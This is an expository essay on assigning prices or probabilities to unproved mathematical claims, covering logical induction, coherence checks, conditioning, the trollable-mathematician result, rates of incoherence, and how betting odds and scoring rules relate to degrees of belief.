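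It would seem better to have a method that became certain of any true claim like this after enough confirmed instances. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that this has a price. MIRI's *New report* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Garrabrant and colleagues also worked, summarises their result. It concerns two forms of claim:

- A Π₁ claim has the form "for every x, P(x)", where a calculation can check P(x) for any given x. Goldbach's conjecture is one.
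- A Π₂ claim has the form "for every x there is a y such that P(x, y)", where a calculation can again check P. The twin prime conjecture is one.

Suppose a computable method's prices converge, meet some plausible coherence conditions, and approach $1 for every true Π₁ claim. Sawin and Demski proved that the prices of some short, true Π₂ claims must then have arbitrarily low limits. A method that learned to be certain of Goldbach's conjecture from its instances would therefore have to be almost certain that some other true claims were false. (The result doesn't imply that the twin prime conjecture is one of them.)

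A logical inductor avoids this because its prices do not approach $1 for Π₁ claims that its axioms cannot prove. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's game market, by contrast, the buyer of any true Π₁ or Π₂ claim has a simple winning strategy, so the prices of these true claims approach $1. If that market is computable, its limiting prices must break one of Sawin and Demski's coherence conditions. Someone who holds a contract on the truth of Goldbach's conjecture might well accept that incoherence, since a logical inductor could undervalue the contract forever.

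### Pricing one conjecture today

None of these theorems determines what a share in Goldbach's conjecture should cost today. Provability induction and the results on random-looking claims apply to the nth claim in a sequence as n grows. Convergence and the bounds for independent sentences apply to a single sentence, but only in the limit. We could set today's price of one conjecture to any value without violating any of these theorems. No program can compute in general how long we must wait for a good price.

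Garrabrant and colleagues suggest relating the claim to many others by placing it in several sequences. For example, "the program outputs 17 on input 32" belongs to all of these:

- "The program outputs 17 on input n", for each n. If 17 has been the output for 5% of the inputs so far, this suggests a price of about 5 cents.
- "The program outputs n on input 32", for each n. At most one of these claims is true, so their prices should add up to no more than $1.
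- "The program's output on input n is greater than n", for each n. If 17 is the output on input 32, the 32nd of these claims is false, so the two prices should add up to no more than $1.

They hope the market will learn enough from such sequences to price the claim sensibly before anyone has the resources to run the program on input 32.

However, the price can depend on which sequence of claims it is based on. If the program's output has always been even for even inputs, a price based on the claims about even inputs would be near $0 instead of 5 cents. This is the reference-class problem. A claim belongs to many classes, and the proportion of true claims varies between them. Garrabrant and colleagues want a reasoner without better information to go by "the rate at which similar claims are true", but they don't say what makes two claims similar.

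Sometimes the answer is clear. Yuan's estimate for a number near 10^100 was for someone who had not tried dividing it by anything. As she rules out small divisors, the number joins narrower classes with more primes in them:

| She knows that N is not divisible by | Chance that N is prime |
|---|---|
| (nothing checked) | about 1 in 230 |
| 2 | about 1 in 115 |
| 2 or 3 | about 1 in 77 |
| 2, 3, 5 or 7 | about 1 in 53 |

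Each row is right for someone who knows only that much, and she should use the lowest row she has reached. The same principle applies to whole sequences in the definition of pseudorandomness: a sequence is pseudorandom with a given frequency only if no efficient rule can pick out a subsequence with a different frequency.

We have no such sequence of similar claims for Goldbach's conjecture. We could put it in a sequence with "1 + 1 = 2", "2 + 2 = 4" and so on, or in one with the negations of those sentences. Both are easy to list, but we can't learn anything about the conjecture from either. We could list all Π₁ claims in order of length, but many of those fail at the first few numbers, whereas long searches have found no counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. The most relevant class is probably something like "natural conjectures about primes that experts believe and that have survived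 long searches", but few of its members have known answers, and nobody has a program that lists them.

Mathematicians often rely on analogies that are even harder to list. In the discussion below Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield quotes the topologist John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about which three-dimensional spaces are spheres. Morgan recalls that experts had no consensus on it until William Thurston proposed a broader conjecture that implied it. Evidence for the broader conjecture then persuaded them that both were true, although none of it directly concerned Poincaré's.

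Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a coauthor of *Logical Induction*, replied in that discussion that a logical inductor does learn from some analogies. If two easily listed sequences of claims usually agree on whether their nth claims are true, the market will use one to price the other. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies pair up claims so neatly. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but added that if mathematicians have a procedure for guessing accurately, then presumably an efficient trader could use it too, and the market's prices would have to become at least as accurate as those guesses. That is a reason to trust the market's long-run prices, but someone who has to bet on Goldbach's conjecture today still has to supply the procedure herself.

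## Checking prices against one another: coherence and Bayesian updating

We can check whether the price of a share in Goldbach's conjecture fits the day's other prices, even though nobody can say what the share should cost today. If it costs 90 cents, for example, a share in the conjecture's negation should cost 10 cents. Such checks don't require knowing which claims are true.

### Three claims that exclude each other

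Take the slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and suppose that a reasoner who has not run it on input 32 quotes these prices:

| Claim | Price |
|---|---|
| The output is 0 | 50 cents |
| The output is 1 | 40 cents |
| The output is 2 | 30 cents |
| Total | $1.20 |

A counterparty can sell her one share of each for a total of $1.20. Exactly one of the shares will pay $1, so he gains 20 cents whatever the output is.

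A trader facing a logical inductor can make the same sale but has to wait for the gain to be safe. Until the list of proved sentences implies that exactly one of the claims is true, all three are true in some plausible worlds, where the trader owes $3 after receiving only $1.20. After the proof, the trader is 20 cents ahead in every plausible world and can sell another set each day for as long as the prices last. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep these prices forever. It could keep them for a million days, because a trader selling one set a day would gain a finite amount, $200,000.

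Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result, which covers a different set of claims each day. If the nth set consists of the three claims about input n, its total price on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the program takes to run. If the total rose above $1.10 on infinitely many days, a trader could sell one of the overpriced sets, wait for the proof that settles it, and then sell another. The trader would make at least 10 cents on each set and never have more than $1.90 at risk.

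This fixes the total of the three prices but not the individual prices. If the program tends to output 2 whenever some other program outputs 17, the price of "the output is 2" should rise once the other program is known to have output 17, and the other two prices should fall to compensate.

### Other relations between claims

The same reasoning covers any linear relation between the truth values of claims, provided that a program can list the instances efficiently:

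| What the axioms prove about each set of claims | What the prices come to satisfy |
|---|---|
| A implies B | B costs at least as much as A |
| A and B are both true or both false | A and B cost the same |
| Exactly three of seven claims are true | The seven prices add up to $3 |

Garrabrant and colleagues call the general theorem affine coherence. It concerns bundles, each made up of some cash and some shares bought or sold. A program must be able to write down the nth bundle in polynomial time, though the numbers of shares may vary continuously with the market's prices. Let Pₙ(Aₙ) be the price of the nth bundle on day n. If every world consistent with the axioms values every bundle at between a and b dollars, then

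a ≤ lim inf Pₙ(Aₙ) and lim sup Pₙ(Aₙ) ≤ b.

The price may fall outside the range, but only by an amount that shrinks to zero. The theorem also holds if a and b are bounds on the bundles' limiting prices instead of their values in consistent worlds. So if the limiting prices satisfy a relation, the market's prices come to satisfy it approximately early on, before they reach those limits.

The total price of the seven claims stays near $3 even when the individual prices don't indicate which three are true. It also stays there as individual prices change, such as when one falls to $0 because the axioms refute its claim, or another rises because its claim probably follows from a high-priced one.

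The theorem requires a fixed limit on the size of the bundles, so it doesn't cover a sequence in which the nth bundle holds one share in each of n claims, exactly one of them true. Putting only 1/n of a share in each claim would keep the bundles within a fixed limit, but the theorem would then imply only that the difference between the average price and 1/n tends to zero, which is true even if the prices always add up to $2.

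### Coherence in the limit

Write P∞(A) for the limit of A's price. For every logical inductor, these limits satisfy three conditions:

- If the axioms prove A, then P∞(A) = 1.
- If the axioms refute A, then P∞(A) = 0.
- If the axioms prove that A and B are not both true, then P∞(A or B) = P∞(A) + P∞(B).

Gaifman's theorem then implies that the limits come from a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms, a property called limit coherence. To see why the last condition holds, suppose that A and B exclude each other and settle at 50 and 40 cents, but "A or B" settles at 70. A trader can buy "A or B" for 70 cents and sell A and B for 90. Once the list contains the proof that A and B exclude each other, these holdings cancel in every plausible world. The trader keeps 20 cents and can repeat the trade the next day.

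Limit coherence alone is a weak requirement, because it allows a reasoner to price both "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" at $1 for every input until she has run the program on that input. Affine coherence rules out such prices.

Garrabrant, Benya Fallenstein and others had earlier studied reasoners that satisfy the three-claim check for every efficiently listed sequence of triples. They proved that such a reasoner is limit coherent if its price for a contradiction also tends to $0 and its prices converge along any efficiently listed sequence in which each sentence implies the next.

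### Ruining the prices on day 23

Suppose that a logical inductor's prices all drop to $0 on day 23 and return to normal on day 24. A trader could pick up a million shares in "1 + 1 = 2" for nothing and make a million dollars. But one day's orders contain only finitely many shares, so the gain is limited. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the market is still a logical inductor, and that the same goes for any change to the prices on finitely many days. (Correcting finitely many days can't rescue a market that fails the criterion, either.)

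Someone who finds three mutually exclusive claims priced at 50, 40 and 30 cents today can make at least 20 cents by selling all three, but has no evidence about whether the market is a logical inductor. A more useful check would measure how bad today's prices are.

### How incoherent are the prices?

De Finetti's test treats all incoherent prices alike. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, ask whether rounding coherent probabilities to two decimal places is really as bad as rounding them to ten, or the reverse, since both can produce incoherent odds. They propose to measure incoherence by dividing the gain that a counterparty can guarantee by the amount at stake, which they call the escrow:

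rate of incoherence = guaranteed gain / escrow.

The rate depends on whose stake we count. For the prices of 50, 40 and 30 cents, if we add up the stakes on the three bets, the results are:

| What counts as the stake | Escrow | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The most the reasoner could lose on each share she buys | 50 + 40 + 30 cents = $1.20 | 1/6 |
| The most the counterparty could lose on each share he sells | 50 + 60 + 70 cents = $1.80 | 1/9 |
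| The size of each bet | 3 × $1 = $3 | 1/15 |

The counterparty may choose how much to bet on each claim to maximize the rate. In an example from Seidenfeld and colleagues, the prices are 60, 70 and 20 cents. If he sells one share of each, he is guaranteed 50 cents and his possible losses on the separate bets total $1.50, so the rate is 1/3. If he leaves out the 20-cent claim, he is guaranteed only 30 cents, but his possible losses total only 70 cents, so the rate rises to 3/7.

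Rounding is much less serious. Suppose exactly one of three claims is true and each should cost a third of a dollar. If the reasoner rounds each price to 33 cents, a counterparty can buy all three for 99 cents and gain one cent. The reasoner could lose 67 cents on each share, or $2.01 in total, so her rate of loss is 1/201, or about 0.5%. If she rounds prices in dollars to ten decimal places, the rate is about one part in 20 billion.

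For a single mathematical claim, the reasoner's possible loss is a poor measure of the stake. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is not a 7 and she pays 10 cents for a share worth $1 if it is. She is certain to lose all 10 cents, a rate of 100%, but the rate would be the same if she had paid a hundredth of a cent. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore measure the stake by the size of the bet, here $1, when they consider failures of logical omniscience. The rate for one claim is then the distance between its price and its truth value, which is 10% if the digit is not a 7 and 90% if it is.

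She can't calculate that rate without computing the digit, but she can calculate the rate for the program's three outputs because she knows that exactly one of the claims is true. She can use this second rate to price further bets.

Suppose someone asks her for a price on "the output is 0 or 1". She could add her prices for the two outputs, 50 and 40 cents, to get 90 cents, or subtract her 30-cent price for "the output is 2" from $1 to get 70 cents. A theorem of Seidenfeld and colleagues implies that any price from 70 to 90 cents keeps her rate of loss at 1/6. At 95 cents the rate would rise to 1/5, because a counterparty could sell her this share and "the output is 2" for a total of $1.25.

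### Bets that a condition can cancel

The checks so far concern prices on one day or in the limit. To compare one day's prices with another's, we need the price of A given B, which is the fair price for a share in A with a refund if B is false.

Buying such a share for p dollars amounts to buying one share in "A and B" and selling p shares in B. If B is false, both holdings are worth nothing. If B is true, the buyer gains 1 − p dollars when A is true and loses p when it is false. The two trades cost nothing overall when

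p = price of "A and B" / price of B.

This is the usual definition of conditional probability. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that a reasoner can price such bets with this kind of ratio without increasing her rate of loss, even if her other prices are incoherent. With prices of 50, 40 and 30 cents, she can charge 50/(50 + 40), or about 56 cents, for a bet that the output is 0, which she will cancel if the output is 2.

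The price of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. This ratio can exceed 100% when a market's prices do not yet reflect that "A and B" implies B. If "A and B" costs 12 cents and B costs 1 cent, the ratio is 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues cap conditional prices at $1, and use $1 when B costs nothing.

Despite these oddities, replacing each day's prices with the prices conditional on B gives a logical inductor for the original axioms plus B. Garrabrant and colleagues call this closure under conditioning. The condition can also grow from day to day. For example, if we start with a logical inductor that has no axioms for arithmetic and condition its prices on day n on the first n axioms of Peano arithmetic, we get a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic.

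When a Bayesian reasoner learns B, her new prices are her old prices conditional on B. Closure under conditioning implies that updating a logical inductor's prices this way gives another logical inductor, but not that a logical inductor updates this way itself when B appears on its own list.

### What today's prices imply about tomorrow's

A Bayesian reasoner cannot expect her price to rise on average. If she is about to learn whether B is true, her price for A today already equals

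P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B),

which is the average of the two prices she might have tomorrow. Logical inductors come to satisfy a similar condition, which Garrabrant and colleagues call "no expected net update". For an efficiently listed sequence of claims, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches the price that the market expects it to have on a chosen later day. The later day can be n + 1, 2n, 2ⁿ or any other that a program can compute without taking too long. (The market's expectation of a future price comes from its prices today for claims such as "the price on day 2n will be above 30 cents".)

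A claim about a digit can trade at 10 cents, and that can match the market's expected future price, even though the price will jump when someone computes the digit. If the market expects a 10% chance that the price will be $1 and a 90% chance that it will be $0, the average is 10 cents. If the market kept pricing new claims at 50 cents while expecting them to cost 60 cents later, traders could profit from the difference.

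Logical inductors also have a related property called self-trust, which means that a high future price counts as good evidence for a claim now. Suppose a claim costs 20 cents today. Today's price for the same claim, conditional on its price being above 95 cents on some later day, approaches at least 95 cents.

Sentences about the market's own prices are an exception. One example is "this sentence will cost less than 50 cents on day 2n". If its price on day 2n is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so its price conditional on that should be near $0, not 50 cents. The theorem avoids this problem by replacing the sharp condition with a weight that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the future price passes the threshold. The market prices the sentence at about 50 cents given only that its future price will be extremely close to 50 cents.

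A Bayesian satisfies the averaging condition exactly and from the first day. A logical inductor satisfies it only as n grows.

### Why the daily changes are not conditioning

In the earlier example, traders A and B's estimates of 60% and 20% set a price of 30 cents for each day's new sentence. The deductive process refutes each sentence the next day. We can compare their market with a Bayesian who treats the two estimates as rival hypotheses and starts with a probability of 1/4 for A's and 3/4 for B's. She also begins at 30 cents, and each refutation halves her odds on A's hypothesis.

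| Sentences refuted so far | Bayesian's price for the next one | Price in the market, if A and B start with $1 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| 1 | 25.7 cents | 30 cents |
| 2 | 23.1 cents | 30 cents |
| 11 | 20.0 cents | 21.5 cents |
| 12 | 20.0 cents | 20 cents |

The market price doesn't move until A is almost out of money. In the full algorithm the price would fall more gradually, but it would still depend on how much A had lost. MarketMaker never uses the previous day's conditional prices.

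Prices can also change because a new trader joins, even on a day when nobody proves anything relevant. Conditioning can't raise a price of $0. If A costs $0, then in coherent prices "A and B" costs $0 too, and so does A given B. But the market whose prices all fell to $0 on day 23 had sensible prices again on day 24.

Treating every price change as the result of learning a sentence like "the price on day 24 is 34 cents" doesn't show what the market learned about mathematics, because the sentence only records the change. This is true even though self-trust suggests that the market's price given this sentence would usually be about 34 cents.

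### Approximate Bayesianism or radical probabilism?

Garrabrant and colleagues list "approximate Bayesianism" among seventeen desirable properties. To satisfy it, a reasoner must have conditional probabilities that roughly obey Bayes' theorem and have the other properties on the list. They cite closure under conditioning as evidence that logical inductors meet this requirement.

Hacking had pointed out in his 1967 paper that this kind of condition doesn't settle how a reasoner should change her prices when she learns something. Bayes' theorem relates prices that she holds at the same time, and the laws of probability don't require her to adopt her old conditional prices as her new ones. The philosopher David Lewis supplied a betting argument for adopting them in the 1970s.

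Suppose the reasoner prices B at 50 cents and "A and B" at 30, so that A given B costs 60. She will soon learn whether B is true, and she plans to price A at 40 cents if it is. A counterparty who knows her plan can make money in three steps:

1. He sells her a share in A for 60 cents, with her money back if B is false.
2. He also sells her a fifth of a share in B for 10 cents.
3. If B turns out to be true, he buys back the share in A for 40 cents.

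If B is true, he makes 20 cents on A and loses 10 on B. If B is false, he refunds the 60 cents and keeps the 10. Either way he gains 10 cents.

The argument assumes that the reasoner will learn either B or its negation and nothing else, and that the counterparty knows in advance how she will respond. Someone who changes her mind by thinking usually can't list beforehand what she might notice.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey held that learning need not make anything certain, a view he called radical probabilism. A glimpse of a cloth by candlelight might raise someone's probability that it is green from 30% to 70% without there being any sentence she now knows for sure. If her price for B changes from P(B) to Q(B) in this way, Jeffrey's rule gives the new price of A as

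Q(A) = P(A given B) × Q(B) + P(A given not B) × Q(not B).

Suppose a bet that pays $1 if A is true costs 70 cents given B and 20 cents given not-B. If thinking moves the price of B from 40 to 60 cents and leaves those conditional prices unchanged, the price of A should move from 40 to 50 cents. If the price of B goes to $1 instead, the price of A should go to 70 cents, which is the result of ordinary conditioning on B.

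Jeffrey's rule assumes that the conditional probabilities stay fixed when the probability of B changes. A logical inductor's conditional prices are ratios of two market prices, and they can change on the same day as any other price. But Jeffrey did not regard his rule as the only reasonable way to revise probabilities. Abram Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* (2020) takes up this view and treats logical induction as an example of rational belief change that isn't Bayesian updating.

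The theorems fit both descriptions because the two sides are talking about different things. "Approximately Bayesian" fairly describes how a logical inductor's prices relate to its conditional prices and to its expectations of later prices. Radical probabilism is a better account of how prices change from one day to the next, since the criterion limits those changes only in the long run and doesn't require the market to have learned any particular sentence.

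### Keeping Bayes' rule

Some researchers still want to learn mathematics by conditioning. Seidenfeld and colleagues accept that uncertainty about a mathematical constant is incoherent, but show that Bayes' rule can reduce the incoherence.

Their example is a reasoner who doesn't know the sixth decimal digit of pi. A square inscribed in a circle covers 2/π of the circle's area, so she can estimate pi by throwing points at the circle at random and recording the proportion that land in the square. She starts with a uniform distribution for 2/π, which is incoherent because 2/π is a constant, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each throw. With 10¹⁶ points, she can become more than 99.9% sure that the sixth digit is 2. As the number of points grows, her rate of incoherence (with the size of the bet as the stake) almost surely tends to zero.

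This is a very slow way to find a digit, but it works because the points land at random, so she knows how likely each result is for any value of 2/π. Proofs don't arrive at random, and someone may have chosen which ones to show her.

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski considers a reasoner who conditions on each theorem that someone proves to her. A program computes her prices, which obey the probability rules for "and", "or" and "not" and are never $0 for a theorem. If she has not priced a claim at $0 or $1, a prover who chooses the theorems can push its price as close to either value as he likes without showing her anything false. Demski credits the proof of this version mainly to Garrabrant.

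To lower the price of X, the prover looks for a theorem Y that costs her at most 50 cents given X. There must be one. Otherwise every theorem would cost more than 50 cents given X and every refutable sentence less than 50, so a program could use her prices to tell theorems from refutable sentences. No program can do that for a theory like Peano arithmetic. Since Y is a theorem, "X implies Y" is one too, and the prover shows her a proof of it. Suppose her probabilities beforehand were these:

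| | Y is true | Y is false |
|---|---|---|
| X is true | 25% | 25% |
| X is false | 30% | 20% |

The proof rules out the case where X is true and Y is false. Her price for X drops from 50 cents to 25/(25 + 30 + 20), or about 33 cents, so her odds on X halve. The prover then finds another such theorem and at least halves them again. After ten rounds, X costs about a tenth of a cent or less. To raise the price, he proves that not-X implies various theorems that she doubted given not-X. By alternating between the two methods, he can keep the price of an independent sentence swinging forever.

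Each step looks reasonable. Demski compares it to learning the Banach–Tarski theorem, which might well lower someone's confidence in the axiom of choice, because the theorem uses that axiom to show that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The reasoner's mistake is to treat each proof as if she had come across it by chance, when the prover picked it because it would lower her price.

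Demski worries mainly that a reasoner might mislead herself, even without a dishonest prover, by the order in which she looks for proofs. If the claim is provable, her price could be close to $0 just before she finds the proof. He also shows that a similar attack works against a reasoner who conditions on "Y is provable" instead of on Y.

A reader suggested that the price would stay within some range if the prover always followed a proof about X with a matching one about not-X. Another suggested that the reasoner should model how the prover chooses what to prove, just as a person judging the colours in a ball pit should consider whether someone is choosing which balls she sees. Demski had not found a good way to do this when he wrote the article.

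A logical inductor's prices converge regardless of the order in which theorems are proved. This holds even if the prover is a program that uses today's prices to choose tomorrow's theorem, because the resulting list of theorems is still a deductive process and the convergence theorem covers every deductive process.

### A prior that a selective prover cannot push around

Sam Eisenstat later found a way for a Bayesian to resist as well, which Demski presents in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The method starts with a random process that draws sentences one at a time. Every sentence has a positive chance of being drawn, and the process rejects any draw that contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A sentence's initial price is the chance that it appears somewhere in the infinite sequence.

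Demski had used a similar process before. Eisenstat treated the sequence as the order in which the reasoner will see sentences proved. If the fifth theorem the reasoner sees proved is Y, she conditions on "the fifth sentence in the sequence is Y" instead of just on Y.

This sets a minimum price for X, because X might be the next sentence drawn as long as the prover's theorems have not ruled it out. If the process draws X 1% of the time, X's price cannot fall below 1 cent until X is refuted, no matter which theorems the prover chooses. In the same way, the chance of drawing not-X sets a maximum price.

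A simplified example shows how this weakens the prover's method. Suppose the process draws X a quarter of the time, draws not-X a quarter of the time, and splits the remaining half equally among ten other claims and their negations. X starts at 50 cents, and the prover shows that X implies each of the ten claims. An ordinary Bayesian who treated the ten as independent coin tosses would cut the price of X to about a tenth of a cent. With Eisenstat's prior, X fails only if the process draws not-X or the negation of one of the ten before it draws X. On any draw, the combined chance of these is at most 1/2, against 1/4 for X, so the price stays at or above 33 cents.

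The prices under Eisenstat's prior also converge, even for sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. If the reasoner eventually sees every logical truth proved, the limiting prices are fully coherent. The limits depend only on which sentences the reasoner eventually sees proved, not on the order. This is an advantage over the logical induction criterion, which doesn't guarantee that the limiting price of an independent sentence is the same for every order of proofs.

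However, Demski's article doesn't establish that the prior learns patterns before they are proved, as a logical inductor must do with the slow program's outputs. Drawing sentences one at a time also makes it hard to give a positive price to infinitely many axioms at once. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, a follow-up from February 2018, looks for a version that instead draws programs, each of which can print an endless list of sentences.

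## Asking someone for odds, and what the answer measures

A logical inductor outputs its prices every day, but we have to ask people for their odds, and their answers depend on how we ask. A number theorist who thinks a conjecture is 50% likely to be true can have good reasons to quote 33 cents or 79 cents for a share in it, or to decline to quote a price.

### De Finetti's game

De Finetti measured a person's degree of belief with a game. She names a price for a share, and her opponent then decides whether to buy one from her or sell her one at that price. (Parents use the same trick when one child cuts the cake and the other picks a slice.)

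Let b be her probability for the claim and p the price she names. She expects to gain p − b dollars if the opponent buys and b − p dollars if he sells. One of these is negative unless p equals b, so b is the only price at which she doesn't care which side he takes.

But she may be able to guess which side he will take. If she is 50% confident and knows that he is 80% confident, she can name 79 cents. He will buy, and she expects to gain 29 cents. She will name an honest price only if she can't guess his choice or if she plans for the one that is worst for her.

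*Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* describes an idealised version in which she commits herself to bets of any size at her announced rates. The opponent knows those rates but has no information about the world that she lacks. An opponent who has computed the 87,653rd digit of pi breaks this last condition, because he always picks the winning side. If she still thinks the digit is 10% likely to be a 7, her expected loss is

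0.1 × (1 − p) + 0.9 × p = 0.1 + 0.8p.

Her expected loss is 18 cents at her honest price of 10 cents, but only 10 cents if she names $0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that someone who has to post odds on a claim she knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood may do better with a price of $1 or $0, even if her evidence supports something in between.

### Two prices instead of one

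Selling a share in a claim for 40 cents has the same results as buying a share in its negation for 60. So anyone who names a price for a claim in de Finetti's game also names one for its negation, and the two must add up to $1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Brian Hedden with pointing out that this is a substantial assumption. An argument that equates beliefs with fair prices already assumes part of its conclusion, that beliefs in a claim and its negation add up to 100%.

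Someone who knows little about a field might not want to trade on those terms. She might pay up to 30 cents for a share in a conjecture and the same for a share in its negation. Buying the negation at 30 cents amounts to selling the conjecture at 70, so her bid for the conjecture (the most she will pay) is 30 cents and her ask (the least she will accept) is 70. She won't trade at prices in between.

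Bids and asks can still expose her to a Dutch book, though the conditions are looser than for single prices. Take the slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2:

| Claim | Bid | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| The output is 0 | 30 cents | 55 cents |
| The output is 1 | 25 cents | 45 cents |
| The output is 2 | 20 cents | 40 cents |
| Total | 75 cents | $1.40 |

A counterparty who sells her all three shares gets 75 cents and owes her $1. If he buys all three from her, he pays $1.40 and collects $1. He could guarantee her a loss only if her bids added up to more than $1 or her asks added up to less than $1.

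Nothing in this procedure rewards her for keeping the two prices close together. Someone who bids $0 and asks $1 for everything never loses a cent, and we learn nothing from her. A wide gap may mean that her opinion is vague, but she may also dislike risk, find small bets a nuisance or suspect that the other party knows more than she does. (A long wait for settlement separates the two prices as well, because the seller has the money in the meantime.)

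She can also connect her beliefs with bets without being obliged to trade. *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (Shafer, 2010) distinguishes offering to bet at certain odds from judging that a strategy for taking advantage of such offers would not multiply the capital it risks by a large factor. She can make that judgement about prices she would never offer to a stranger. The judgement resembles the logical induction criterion, but it concerns what she thinks efficient traders would achieve against the prices rather than what they can actually achieve.

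### Paying for inaccuracy

A scoring rule needs no opponent to choose a side. She reports a probability r and later pays a penalty that depends on r and on whether the claim turned out to be true. Under the quadratic rule, the penalty is (1 − r)² dollars if the claim is true and r² dollars if it is false. If her actual probability is b, her expected penalty is

b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = r² − 2br + b = (r − b)² + b(1 − b).

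Her report has no effect on the last term, b(1 − b). The other term, (r − b)², is zero when r = b and positive otherwise, so honesty minimises her expected penalty. For someone who thinks the digit is 10% likely to be a 7, the figures are:

| She reports | Penalty if it is a 7 | Penalty if it is not | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1 | 0 | 10 cents |
| 10% | 81 cents | 1 cent | 9 cents |
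| 50% | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |
| 70% | 9 cents | 49 cents | 45 cents |

The penalty has to use the square of the distance between her report and the truth. If it were just the distance, she would face the same calculation as against the opponent who had computed the digit, and she would report 0%.

The quadratic rule is equivalent to a long series of small bets. If the price of a share rises slowly from $0, she can place these bets by buying a fiftieth of a share for every cent it rises, until it reaches r. If the claim is false, she loses the r² dollars she paid. If it is true, she gains 2r − r² dollars, which is $1 minus (1 − r)². The extra dollar doesn't depend on r, so she has the same reasons for choosing r as under the scoring rule. Each purchase is worth making while the price is below her probability, so she should stop buying when the price reaches it.

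The three procedures make different demands:

| Procedure | She announces | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| De Finetti's game | one price | an opponent who knows no more than she does and whose choice she can't predict |
| Bid and ask | two prices | some reason for her to keep the prices close together |
| Quadratic scoring rule | one probability | someone who will settle the claim and collect the penalty |

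With all of them, reading her answer as a belief also requires that a dollar be worth the same to her however much money she has and whether or not the claim is true.

### Three people who all quote 33 cents

Suppose the number theorist's savings and prospects will be worth $100,000 if the conjecture is true and $50,000 if it is false, perhaps because she has a stake in a company whose product relies on it. She thinks the conjecture is 50% likely. Suppose also that she has logarithmic utility, meaning she values wealth W at log W. An extra dollar is then worth 1/W to her, or half as much when she has $100,000 as when she has $50,000.

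If she buys a small share at price p, she gains 1 − p when she is rich and loses p when she is poor. The price is fair to her when these balance:

0.5 × (1 − p)/100 = 0.5 × p/50.

This gives 1 − p = 2p, so her fair price is 33 cents. A share in the negation pays when she needs the money more, so the same calculation gives a fair price of 67 cents. The two prices add up to $1, so they are coherent and nobody can make a Dutch book against her. But she doesn't believe the conjecture is 33% likely or its negation 67% likely.

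For anyone with logarithmic utility, the fair price of a small share satisfies

p/(1 − p) = [b/(1 − b)] × (wealth if false / wealth if true).

We therefore can't recover her belief from the price unless we know how her wealth depends on the claim. These three people would give identical answers:

| Her probability | Wealth if true | Wealth if false | Fair price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 100 | 100 | 33 cents |
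| 50% | 100 | 50 | 33 cents |
| 80% | 400 | 50 | 33 cents |

*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, a chapter in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) that reprints 1988 work by Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler, examines this problem for scoring rules, promissory notes (in effect, shares) and lotteries. In the lottery procedure, the person being asked compares a prize that she wins if the claim is true with the same prize won by a random draw. We adjust the chance of winning the draw until she has no preference. If she has no other stake in the claim, that chance equals her probability whatever her attitude to risk, because both options leave her with one of the same two amounts of money and only the chances matter.

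With scoring rules and promissory notes, her attitude to risk can distort the answer even when she has no other stake in the claim, although the distortion vanishes as the payments shrink to zero. Once she does have another stake, none of the three procedures reliably measures her degree of belief. The number theorist would also give a chance of one in three in the lottery if the prize were small, and would report 33% under a quadratic rule with small penalties. Switching procedures or comparing their answers doesn't help, because all three give the same wrong number. Seidenfeld and colleagues put the conclusion in the title of a 1990 paper, *When Fair Betting Odds Are Not Degrees of Belief*.

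Kadane and colleagues report particularly extreme results for a market at equilibrium. To see how this can happen, suppose two mathematicians have logarithmic utility and $100 each. They can buy or sell shares in a conjecture at 60 cents, and each trades until she no longer wants to.

| Her probability | Her trades | Wealth if true | Wealth if false | Fair price for one more small share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
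| 90% | buys 125 shares | $150 | $25 | 60 cents |
| 30% | sells 125 shares | $50 | $175 | 60 cents |

Each has created an outside stake by trading. The first has now bet so much on the conjecture that another share isn't worth more than 60 cents to her, and the second has bet so much against it that she won't sell another share for less. Anyone who asked them for fair odds now would conclude that they agreed, although their holdings show that they don't.

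### How much money should depend on the answer?

Large penalties make people cautious. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* reports that Winkler and Murphy studied this effect for the quadratic scoring rule in 1970. With the utility functions they examined, people who dislike risk spread their reported probabilities too evenly, and people who enjoy it concentrate them too much.

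For example, someone with $100, logarithmic utility and no other stake in a conjecture might consider it 90% likely. If the largest possible penalty is $90, an honest report would cost her about $73 were the conjecture false, leaving her with $27. Her expected utility is higher if she reports about 80%, which raises her average penalty but leaves her with about $43 if the conjecture is false. If the largest possible penalty were $1, she would report 89.9%.

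De Finetti wanted to limit the stakes for this kind of reason, but small penalties do little to make her think hard. With the $1 rule, reporting 80% instead of 90% raises her expected penalty by (0.9 − 0.8)², or one cent. Ramsey had already noticed that people may have a "reluctance to bother with trifles". If a claim takes an hour of thought to price properly, one cent is hardly an incentive, and nobody can tell from her 80% whether she thought about it carefully.

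Bets can also interfere with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets but not both, because if he lost both he would have to walk home. A Dutch book usually needs several bets at once, and someone who would accept each bet separately might not accept the whole set. If we ask a mathematician for prices on fifty conjectures, she may price each one as if it were the only bet she would have to honour.

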